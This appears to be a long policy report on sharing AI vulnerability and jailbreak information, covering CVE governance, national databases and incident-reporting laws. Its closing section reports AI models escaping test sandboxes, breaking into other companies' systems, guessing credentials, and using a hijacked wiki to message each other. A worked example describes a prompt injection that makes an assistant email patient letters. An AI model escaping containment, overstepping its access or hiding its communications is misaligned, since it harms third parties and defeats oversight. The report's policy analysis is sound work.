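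*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry body IT-ISAC, argued for using the information-sharing centres that already exist. CISA (2025) had also published a voluntary process for sharing AI vulnerabilities, which includes international partners. A hospital might reasonably prefer to get AI warnings from the health-care sharing centre it already belongs to, but that centre is less likely to have specialists who can judge a jailbreak.

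Andersen wanted to design the government's centre well enough that companies would not create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed the SAFE guidelines. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. NVIDIA and other companies had formed the alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

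SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected and publish lessons for everyone else. Near misses are worth including. If an AI agent tries and fails to reach a hospital's patient records, there may be no vulnerability to assign a number to and no patch to issue, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. But other hospitals running the same agent would want to know about the attempt. SAFE's main weakness in August was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

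O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and other finders report a model's dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, whether or not anyone has bypassed the model's safeguards. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders" such as government agencies, to give them as much time as possible before the information becomes public. How dangerous a jailbreak is depends largely on capabilities that aren't themselves flaws, such as knowledge of chemistry, so a coordinator for jailbreaks would need this information too. The proposal relies on Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements.

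Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse fits the researcher's case best. It would receive and grade jailbreaks and help developers share ways to block them, for example by securely hosting data for training filters. Participating developers would fund the bounties. The clearinghouse could build on the link between FLARE-AI and CERT/CC, but it doesn't yet have a host or a budget.

### Gold Eagle and its critics

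Gold Eagle is the largest of these efforts, but it mainly concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026. When it launched in July, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. It is meant to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check and combine their findings, and get fixes to the operators of important systems.

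The programme still matters for AI flaws because its reports go through VINCE, the CERT/CC system that also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have enough funding for the analysts a programme of this size needs. Without more money, she expected reports to wait for weeks or months. A jailbreak report could wait behind thousands of reports about software flaws.

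Other critics question whether the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. He would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* points out that three private projects with overlapping aims had started in the previous month. Moussouris also doubts that researchers and software maintainers trust Treasury. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the agency had no part in the administration's newest AI security project.

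Some of the same people think Gold Eagle could be useful. Moussouris thinks it could help greatly if it removes duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard thinks checking reports is less necessary because companies have become better at recognising AI-generated errors. He thinks the government can contribute most by telling people about vulnerabilities and what to do about them. These views are from the first month, and the government doesn't appear to have published figures that could settle the disagreement.

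### Attackers would target a central store

Moussouris warns that attackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of hacking more than a thousand projects and companies. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The concern is realistic, since Luta Security notes that CISA's access keys sat in a public code repository for six months.

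Moussouris advises controlling access strictly and planning for a break-in. A clearinghouse can also store less. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, and a clearinghouse could similarly delete the weapon instructions after experts had rated them. It could encrypt the paragraph so that only the affected developers could read it, and keep just the ID, dates and list of models for its own use.

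Jailbreaks could still be stolen without a central clearinghouse, because researchers would send the same text to several companies by several routes. A theft from one company would expose that text, while a theft from the clearinghouse could expose hundreds of jailbreaks. This is a good reason for the clearinghouse to store as little as possible, but a weak reason to leave developers to find each jailbreak separately.

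### Competitors could collude or withhold information

Companies that regularly exchange secrets could also discuss prices or release dates, or agree that none of them will fix an expensive problem. The Forum says it designed its agreement to comply with competition law, and the limits on what members can share and how they can use it should help. However, outsiders can't check how members use the information. SAFE's draft principles call for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. This would protect against one dominant company, but not necessarily against several that share an interest.

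The more common problem is probably that companies withhold reports. A company that reports a jailbreak to its competitors admits a weakness and helps them improve their products, while a company that stays silent still receives the others' reports. The Forum adds that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits.

American law gives companies some reason to worry about sharing flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits after reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers protection from liability and competition law, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Congress apparently extended it, since EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*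 (2026) described it in mid-November as nearing its end. The Act also covers cyber threat information, so it may not apply to a jailbreak that only produces a recipe for a poison.

Stronger legal protection would encourage sharing, and O'Brien and colleagues also want mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities. The Forum warns that too broad a duty to report may make companies reluctant to share early warnings voluntarily. Accepting reports from outside researchers would reduce withholding without a new duty, since Company A can't withhold a jailbreak that the researcher has already sent to the clearinghouse.

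### Secrecy can hide slow fixes

While a flaw is secret, customers can't ask why it hasn't been fixed. Published totals can still show delays, as Anthropic's figures for software flaws do, but the Forum publishes nothing similar for jailbreaks.

Developers can fairly reply that a public deadline may push them to release a poor filter that blocks harmless questions about chemistry. But a notice that leaves out the paragraph puts much less pressure on them than full publication would, and they can use the notice to explain why they need more time.

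Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. Moussouris gives similar advice for Gold Eagle and recommends starting to measure before the programme changes anything, so that people can tell whether it helped.

A company's average time to fix can be misleading if it includes only fixed flaws. Suppose Company B blocks nine jailbreaks in ten days each and leaves a tenth jailbreak open for 300 days. Its average would be ten days, however long the last jailbreak remained open. The clearinghouse should therefore publish the number of open flaws and the age of the oldest one next to the average.

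## Keeping national vulnerability databases compatible

When an embargo ends, many organisations learn of the flaw from a national database instead of the CVE list. National databases translate CVE Records, add severity scores and product names, and often give each entry their own number. A hospital in Zagreb and one in Chengdu can still tell that entries in their national databases describe the same flaw if both contain the same CVE ID. This works only while the CVE Program keeps issuing IDs and every country keeps using them. In April 2025 the program nearly stopped issuing IDs, and some organisations began planning for a future without CVE.

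### The funding scare of April 2025

MITRE runs the CVE Program under a contract with CISA that was due to expire on 16 April 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned of "deterioration of national vulnerability databases and advisories" and of harm to security tools and critical infrastructure. If the contract had lapsed, the CVE website would have stayed online, so hospitals could still have looked up old vulnerabilities. But MITRE would have added no new CVEs after that day, and each database would have had to name each new vulnerability itself.

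CISA extended the contract at the last moment. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the contract was worth $57.8 million and had an option to continue for 11 months, until 16 March 2026. The CVE Program's minutes show that the Board met on the day of the deadline and heard there would be no interruption.

CISA later disputed that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, called it "a contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed. But Barsoum credited CISA with finding "incremental funding". Pete Allor, a Board member, said the program used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). These accounts are compatible if CISA had the money but had not committed it in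 time. A lapse would have done the same damage to anyone who depends on CVE IDs, whether CISA lacked the money or signed too late.

Others prepared for a repeat. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE IDs so it could keep assigning them. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that two alternatives emerged almost at once: the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that Allor co-founded to take over MITRE's work, and GCVE, a decentralised numbering system from Luxembourg.

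### Who pays for CVE and who controls it

The CVE Program told its Board in January 2026 that there was "no funding cliff in March". In March, CSO Online reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the program now had a protected line in CISA's budget. This should prevent a sudden lapse, although Congress could still cut CISA's overall budget.

CISA's contract with MITRE is secret. One Board member has asked for it repeatedly, but MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request has also gone unanswered. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the funding lasts or how CISA measures MITRE's performance.

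The Board approves the program's rules but has little control over MITRE. CSO Online describes the Board as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final decisions. Tod Beardsley, a Board member and former CISA employee, made a similar complaint on the blog of the security company runZero (2026). He wants the Board to have authority to make MITRE update its website and require better data. The Board has 24 seats, including three for non-voting or liaison roles. CISA holds three of the 24 seats, and no foreign government holds any.

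A proposal in Congress, Amendment 812 to the annual defence bill, would change this arrangement considerably:

| | In mid-2026 | Under Amendment 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | The US government, through CISA |
| Board | 21 members and three liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Appointments | CISA has no power to appoint members | CISA's director appoints all rotating members, after considering outside recommendations |
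| Foreign governments | No seats | Officials may hold rotating seats |
| Money | CISA pays year by year | Funds do not expire at the end of the year, and CISA may accept foreign contributions |

CISA's director could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. On 30 June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected the rule for debating the defence bill, so it did not vote on the amendment. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials warned in August against rules that could limit the program's ability to adapt.

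Beardsley likes much of the amendment but worries that open US government control would encourage other countries to build their own numbering systems. He also sees reason for optimism because other countries cooperate readily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The comparison is limited, because an intelligence service can use an unfixed vulnerability to break into another country's computers.

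CISA argues that it should lead the CVE program because private organisations have conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a reasonable objection to handing CVE to a security company, but a weak one to handing it to a non-profit or a body that several governments fund, since neither has shareholders. CISA also wants foreign partners to have more say. Nick Andersen of CISA told MeriTalk that they should feel ownership of the program, to avoid "a fractured vulnerability ecosystem".

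### The US National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, uses CVE IDs instead of its own. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the NVD copies each new CVE Record within about an hour. The delays occur afterward, when analysts add severity scores and affected versions.

In early 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work, leaving thousands of records without scores or product names. Meanwhile, Starks reports that submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The CVE list gained over 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. The list grew by about 170 entries a day up to mid-April and by more than 300 a day over the following five months.

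In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and began giving priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, software used by the US federal government, and software the government classes as critical. These priorities are sensible for an American agency with limited staff, but hospitals in other countries have relied on the same free work. The NVD page for a vulnerability in a Croatian appointment program that nobody is exploiting yet may contain little beyond what the CNA wrote. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers at OWASP, told Starks that "a huge and growing percentage" of new CVE Records have no machine-readable product name.

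On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. Its request had 30 questions, with answers due by 13 October. NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated", and asked how AI could help run it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, replied that the problem goes beyond the NVD. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. The institute's *CVE at a Crossroads* explains its general plan to separate naming vulnerabilities from everything else. A Global Vulnerability Catalog, funded by several governments, companies and charities, would succeed the CVE Program and keep all existing IDs. National or regional programmes would then add whatever their users need.

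Under this plan, NIST could keep its American priorities without weakening the common list. The catalogue would also reject records whose fields did not follow a fixed format. MITRE's Ollama record, which has "n/a" for supplier, product and version, would presumably be rejected. Getting other governments to pay would be the hard part, because they have had CVE for free since 1999. CISA could help by publishing the program's annual budget, as the Institute recommends, so that those governments know what costs they would be sharing.

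### How other databases relate to CVE

| Database | Who runs it | Identifier | Use of CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Vulnerability Database (EUVD) | ENISA | EUVD-year-number | Imports CVE data and shows the CVE ID beside its own |
| GCVE | CIRCL keeps the directory; each numbering authority assigns its own IDs | GCVE-authority-year-number | Includes every CVE ID under authority 0 |
| JVN iPedia, Japan | JPCERT/CC and the government agency IPA | JVNDB-year-number | Lists the CVE ID beside its own |
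| CNNVD, China | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | CNNVD-year and month-number | Lists a CVE ID if it has matched one |
| CNVD, China | CNCERT/CC, the national CSIRT | CNVD-year-number | Lists a CVE ID if it has matched one |

**The European Union.** The EUVD opened in May 2025, a month after the funding scare, but it was created to meet an existing requirement of the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. ENISA's *Consult the European Vulnerability Database to enhance your digital security* explains that the database automatically takes in CVE data, suppliers' advisories and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. National CSIRTs add their own warnings. Its three dashboards show critical vulnerabilities, exploited ones and those that European CSIRTs have coordinated. None is specific to AI, so flaws in AI products appear among the rest.

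Automatic importing keeps the EUVD compatible with CVE but also makes it dependent on it. If MITRE had stopped adding entries in April 2025, ENISA could have kept publishing EUVD numbers, but it would have lost one of its largest sources of new entries.

ENISA can also assign CVE IDs. Since becoming a CNA in January 2024, it has been able to assign them to vulnerabilities that EU CSIRTs discover or that are reported to them, provided no other CNA covers the product. It became a Root in November 2025. ENISA later counted over 90 European CNAs, out of 510 worldwide, that could voluntarily move under it, but only seven had done so. ENISA describes its aim as "reinforcing, rather than fragmenting" the shared identifiers.

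A source told CSO Online that some Europeans don't want to link their technical data to a US-funded service. People have reportedly begun to discuss amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, so that it refers to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. A hospital would notice little difference if every ENISA number still came with a CVE ID, but people outside Europe would have to search two lists if companies could use the ENISA number alone.

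**Luxembourg.** GCVE removes the need for a central office to approve each number. Every numbering authority has its own number, which forms part of its identifiers, so two authorities can't accidentally issue the same identifier. Existing CVE numbers can be converted without a lookup table, so CVE-2025-63389 becomes GCVE-0-2025-63389. Each authority also sets its own policy on what to include. An organisation that wanted to number jailbreaks could do so as a GCVE authority without persuading anyone that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. But it would still have to persuade hospitals and security companies to read its entries, and GCVE is much newer and less widely used than CVE.

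In Japan, IPA receives reports of vulnerabilities, and JPCERT/CC works with the suppliers and publishes advisories with them. JPCERT/CC is also a CVE Root, so it can both supervise CVE numbering in Japan and publish a Japanese entry with a matching CVE ID. Japan has had its own database since 2004 without creating a rival to CVE, which is good evidence that national numbers can coexist with a common one. The system is built around faults in software products, so it can handle a leak through an AI assistant more easily than a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses.

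Neither Chinese database is part of CVE's hierarchy of Roots. Their staff decide what to list, and no foreign body can ask them to merge a duplicate or reject an entry. Some foreign companies are wary of reporting unpublished flaws to CNNVD because the organisation that runs it is linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, calls for tracking vulnerabilities and incidents in AI products and for a mechanism to report and share them, but it does not set out a numbering scheme. CNVD gave the Ollama flaw the same kind of number it gives flaws in other software.

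The CVE list has no settled AI category either. In April 2025 the CVE Program listed AI-related tagging of CVE Records among the Board's planned actions, but its August 2026 rules contain nothing about such tags. A tag would be an easy improvement, because databases that import CVE Records could import it too. It would make existing entries about AI easier to find but would not help with flaws that never get a CVE ID.

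### The Ollama flaw in three databases

The Ollama flaw shows how much information is kept when a vulnerability record moves between lists. The first column covers MITRE's CVE Record, the second shows what happens when a database such as the NVD imports that record, and the third covers the Chinese entry.

| Information | CVE list | NVD import | CNVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common number | CVE-2025-63389 | The same | None |
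| First published | 18 December 2025 | After the CVE Record | 1 March 2025 |
| Description | Authentication bypass | The same | No login by default |
| Affected versions | Up to 0.12.3, in the description only | The same, until somebody adds structured data | None listed |
| Severity | 9.8, "critical", added by CISA | Can include CISA's score | High |

The import keeps all of the entry's information but doesn't fix its problems. The hospital in Zagreb can find the entry by its CVE ID in the CVE list and the NVD, but not in CNVD. Both American lists lack the product name, so the hospital's scanner will have trouble with the entry until somebody adds it.

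Moving between the CVE list and CNVD loses much more information. Anyone who waited for the flaw's CVE ID missed more than nine months of warning. The two severity ratings may be equivalent despite their different labels, because CNVD has three levels with "high" at the top, while CVSS has "critical" above "high". A program that translated CNVD's "high" directly into CVSS's "high" would make the flaw seem less serious than either organisation intended.

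A one-line cross-reference in either entry would have connected them. But someone still has to determine whether the two descriptions concern the same flaw, which requires technical knowledge and, in this case, the ability to read Chinese. An AI model could suggest likely matches across languages for a person to check.

### Which database is fastest

The best-known comparison dates from 2017, when the security company Recorded Future found that vulnerabilities appeared in CNNVD an average of 13 days after first public disclosure, compared with 33 days for the NVD. CNNVD's staff gathered information from many public sources, whereas the NVD's staff waited for a CVE Record.

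The following year, Recorded Future reported that CNNVD had changed the original publication dates of more than 250 vulnerabilities, which hid delays that the company had noticed earlier. The company inferred from the pattern of delays that Chinese intelligence had held back some serious entries while considering how to use them. Even if that inference is wrong, the changed dates can't be used to measure how quickly CNNVD publishes vulnerabilities.

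"Last modified" dates can also change for harmless reasons. In February 2026 the CVE Program planned to standardise the date formats in its older records, and warned that many would then appear as modified even though their meaning had not changed. A researcher who compared databases by these dates would mistake this for a burst of new work. Comparing copies of each database saved at regular intervals is safer.

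The 2017 averages are weak evidence about today's delays. The NVD now copies records within an hour, so most of the waiting happens before a CVE Record exists or while the record waits for enrichment. The Ollama case fits the older finding that Chinese databases can be faster, but it involves only one flaw. Entry counts are also a poor test of coverage, because one database may use three entries for a problem that another lists once.

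### Three designs for AI flaws

Suppose governments want a common name for the researcher's jailbreak, which affects five models from Companies A, B and C. They could build one central list, let many organisations number flaws in a shared format, or keep separate lists and record which entries describe the same flaw. CVE combines parts of the first two approaches. It keeps one list under one set of rules but delegates most of the numbering to other organisations.

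With one central vulnerability list, everyone looks in the same place, and one set of rules determines whether a jailbreak gets one, three or five IDs. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the best case for this design. It argues that if the common list breaks up, each defender has to work out which vulnerability an alert refers to. Under its plan, governments would share a list and compete or experiment only in the services built on it.

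The most obvious danger is that the lapse of a single contract could stop new entries worldwide, as could have happened in April 2025. Having several funders would reduce that risk, but it would not settle disagreements between governments about what counts as a flaw, a problem specific to AI. When governments disagree, the operators of a central list have to side with one of them or leave the entry out. They could avoid most of these disputes by listing only flaws that nearly everyone objects to, such as help with chemical weapons. The drug error would probably qualify too.

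In a federation with delegated numbering, ENISA could assign IDs to flaws in European AI products, JPCERT/CC could do the same in Japan, and each could continue if US funding stopped. A federation also suits AI models that companies build on other companies' models. The CVE Program has been testing a way for "downstream" suppliers to add their own product's status to a record about a component they use. If Company B built two models on another developer's base model, that developer could publish the record, and Company B could then add that both of its models are affected. Hospitals using Company B's models would need only one ID to follow the flaw from the base model to the product they run.

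The risk is that the same vulnerability gets more than one identifier. In 2025 a CNA assigned CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that already had them from other CNAs, and it rejected the duplicate records after its supervising Root contacted it. This worked because the CNA had a supervisor and the records concerned identifiable software. In a looser federation such as GCVE, two authorities could give the same jailbreak different identifiers and each keep its own. Duplicates would be more common for jailbreaks than for software, because jailbreaks can be reworded and the authorities might sincerely disagree about whether two versions are the same flaw.

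**Separate lists joined by a mapping.** In this design, CNVD, the CVE list and a wider list of AI flaws keep their own definitions, and a public file records how their entries relate. This requires very little trust because anyone can compare entries that are already public. China and the United States could therefore both take part without sharing secrets, money or a governing board. Only this design, of the three, could start without a new agreement between governments.

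A mapping needs more than an equals sign. Suppose a Chinese database has one entry for the paragraph of text, the CVE list has a separate ID for each company's repair, and a wider AI list has one entry for the method:

| First entry | Second entry | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese entry | Wider list's entry | The same flaw |
| Chinese entry | CVE ID for Company A's models | The first includes the second |
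| CVE ID for Company A's models | CVE ID for Company C's model | The same method, with separate repairs |

If the file recorded all three pairs as "the same", a program could treat Company C's model as safe because Company A had fixed its own.

Mappings also go out of date when CNAs split or merge CVE IDs, so somebody has to update the file each time. Chaining mappings compounds their errors. If 5% of the links between each pair of lists are wrong, and the errors are independent, following two links gives a wrong result almost 10% of the time. Linking every list directly to one common list, as Mann and Christey proposed for software, keeps the chains short.

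The most promising arrangement is a federation of countries that accept common rules, with a mapping to the databases of countries that don't. ENISA and JPCERT/CC already take part in such a federation for software. China's databases use their own numbers, but staff outside China could start linking their public AI entries now. Maintaining the mapping would require a few people who understand AI and read both Chinese and English, and an organisation willing to pay them for years, because without updates it would soon direct users such as hospitals to the wrong entries.

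## Meeting different countries' reporting laws with one report

A company may be legally required to report a flaw in its product when attackers exploit it. Several governments require companies to report certain flaws or incidents within days, often before a fix exists. A company that sells an AI product in Europe, China and the United States could have to report one problem to several authorities, each with its own deadline and severity threshold.

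### Who must report what

These are the main duties as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | A national CSIRT and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | 11 September 2026 |
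| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
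| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Providers of network products | Vulnerabilities in their products | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | 1 September 2021 |
| China's 2025 incident measures | Network operators | Incidents above a set level of severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 1 November 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
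| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and any remote computing the software needs to work. An assistant that a hospital installs on its own computers is therefore covered, but a chatbot that people use only through a website probably isn't. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer files once, through a single platform. The notification goes to the CSIRT in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment, and that CSIRT passes it to CSIRTs in the other EU countries where the product is on sale.

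The duty to report a vulnerability starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A manufacturer that finds and fixes a flaw before then doesn't have to report it through this channel, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The manufacturer has little control over when the reporting period starts, because it can learn of an attack from a customer's complaint or a news story. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

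The AI Act has separate duties for models and for the systems built on them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

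Model providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

China's 2021 rules have the widest trigger, since a company must report a vulnerability whether or not anyone has exploited it. The country's 2025 measures require whoever runs the affected network to report incidents, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million people.

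The American state laws have the narrowest trigger for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

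These state laws regulate developers and place no duty on outside researchers, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). They also give researchers no safe harbour. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and that three of its four triggers would not require any harm.

### One exploited flaw in three markets

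Suppose Company C sells an appointment assistant to hospitals, including ones in Zagreb, Chengdu and San Diego. The assistant runs on the hospitals' computers and uses Company C's own frontier model. At 9:00 on Monday 9 November 2026, the Zagreb hospital reports that somebody sent the assistant a message with hidden instructions, and that the assistant emailed other patients' letters to the sender. Company C releases a fix on 20 November.

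| Deadline | Report | Does Company C have to file it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, 9:00 | EU early warning | Yes, because an attacker has exploited the flaw |
| 11 November | Chinese vulnerability report | Yes, because the product on sale in China has the flaw |
| 12 November, 9:00 | EU notification | Yes |
| 14 November | First report under the EU code of practice | Only if the leak is a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model |
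| 24 November | California report | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| 4 December | EU final report | Yes, within 14 days of the fix |

Small changes to the facts would change the list. If Company C's own testers had found the flaw in October, before any attack, only the Chinese deadline would have applied. If Company C had licensed its model from another developer, it would have had no duties under the code or SB 53. The model's developer might have had some, but only after hearing about the attack.

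The hospitals have reporting duties too. The Zagreb hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the Croatian data protection authority about the leaked letters, while the Chengdu hospital may have only four hours to report if attackers steal enough of its records.

If a chatbot confuses two drugs, its maker may not have to tell any authority before the error hurts somebody. The error isn't a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act because there is no attacker, and the incident laws apply only after an incident. The exception is a chatbot that counts as a medical device, which has its own safety rules.

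### A common core with national additions

Much of the information in Company C's reports is the same. It could write one core report and add what each law requires.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Common core | The company, the product and version, when the company learned of the flaw, what happened, known effects, and any fix or workaround |
| EU addition | The EU countries where the product is on sale, and how sensitive the company considers the information |
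| Chinese addition | The flaw's technical characteristics and the scope of its impact |
| California addition, if needed | Why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model |

The core should also include a reserved CVE ID so that the authorities in Zagreb and Beijing can later check whether they received reports of the same flaw. No deadline in the table depends on having the ID.

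Company C shouldn't send every authority the most detailed version of its report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit within 72 hours, and the detailed description isn't due until the final report. China requires technical details within two days. Company C should put the exact hidden instructions in a separate attachment so it can leave them out where the law doesn't require them.

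The authorities can't easily forward reports to each other instead. China's rules forbid anyone who discovers a vulnerability from sharing it, before it is published, with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Chengdu could therefore tell Company C about the flaw, but not ENISA or an international clearinghouse. California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the federal government, but not with other developers whose models could fail in the same way. The EU's rules are less restrictive, since Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

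A common form also can't help if a company decides it has nothing to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs escalating and tested them on ten real and constructed incidents. The criteria worked only when the definitions were clear and the necessary data were available. Gaps in either produced systematic blind spots, however good the criteria were.

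### Incidents during research and testing

The meaning of "serious incident" became a practical dispute in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had informed the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026). In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

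OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

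The companies' best defence is an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear which rule applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants the Commission to settle this quickly. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

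The definition of a serious incident is another obstacle. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch) concludes that only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face case, and that "property" appears to mean physical objects, none of which were damaged.

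Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless think OpenAI had a duty to report. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "(self-)exfiltration" of its weights. A model that exfiltrates itself is both the attacker and what is stolen, so the guidelines arguably cover attacks by models. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release played the largest part in the incident, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Because the incident involved a model on the market, a useful report also had to describe the internal one.

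This is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose. A closed test deserves an exemption because any harm should stay inside it, and that reason no longer applies once a model has broken into another company's servers. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and much of the argument depends on Sol's release date. If only internal models had escaped, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for staying silent. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models that companies never release may fall under the Act.

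Two other cases suggest that companies are unsure where the threshold lies. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report on that case (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

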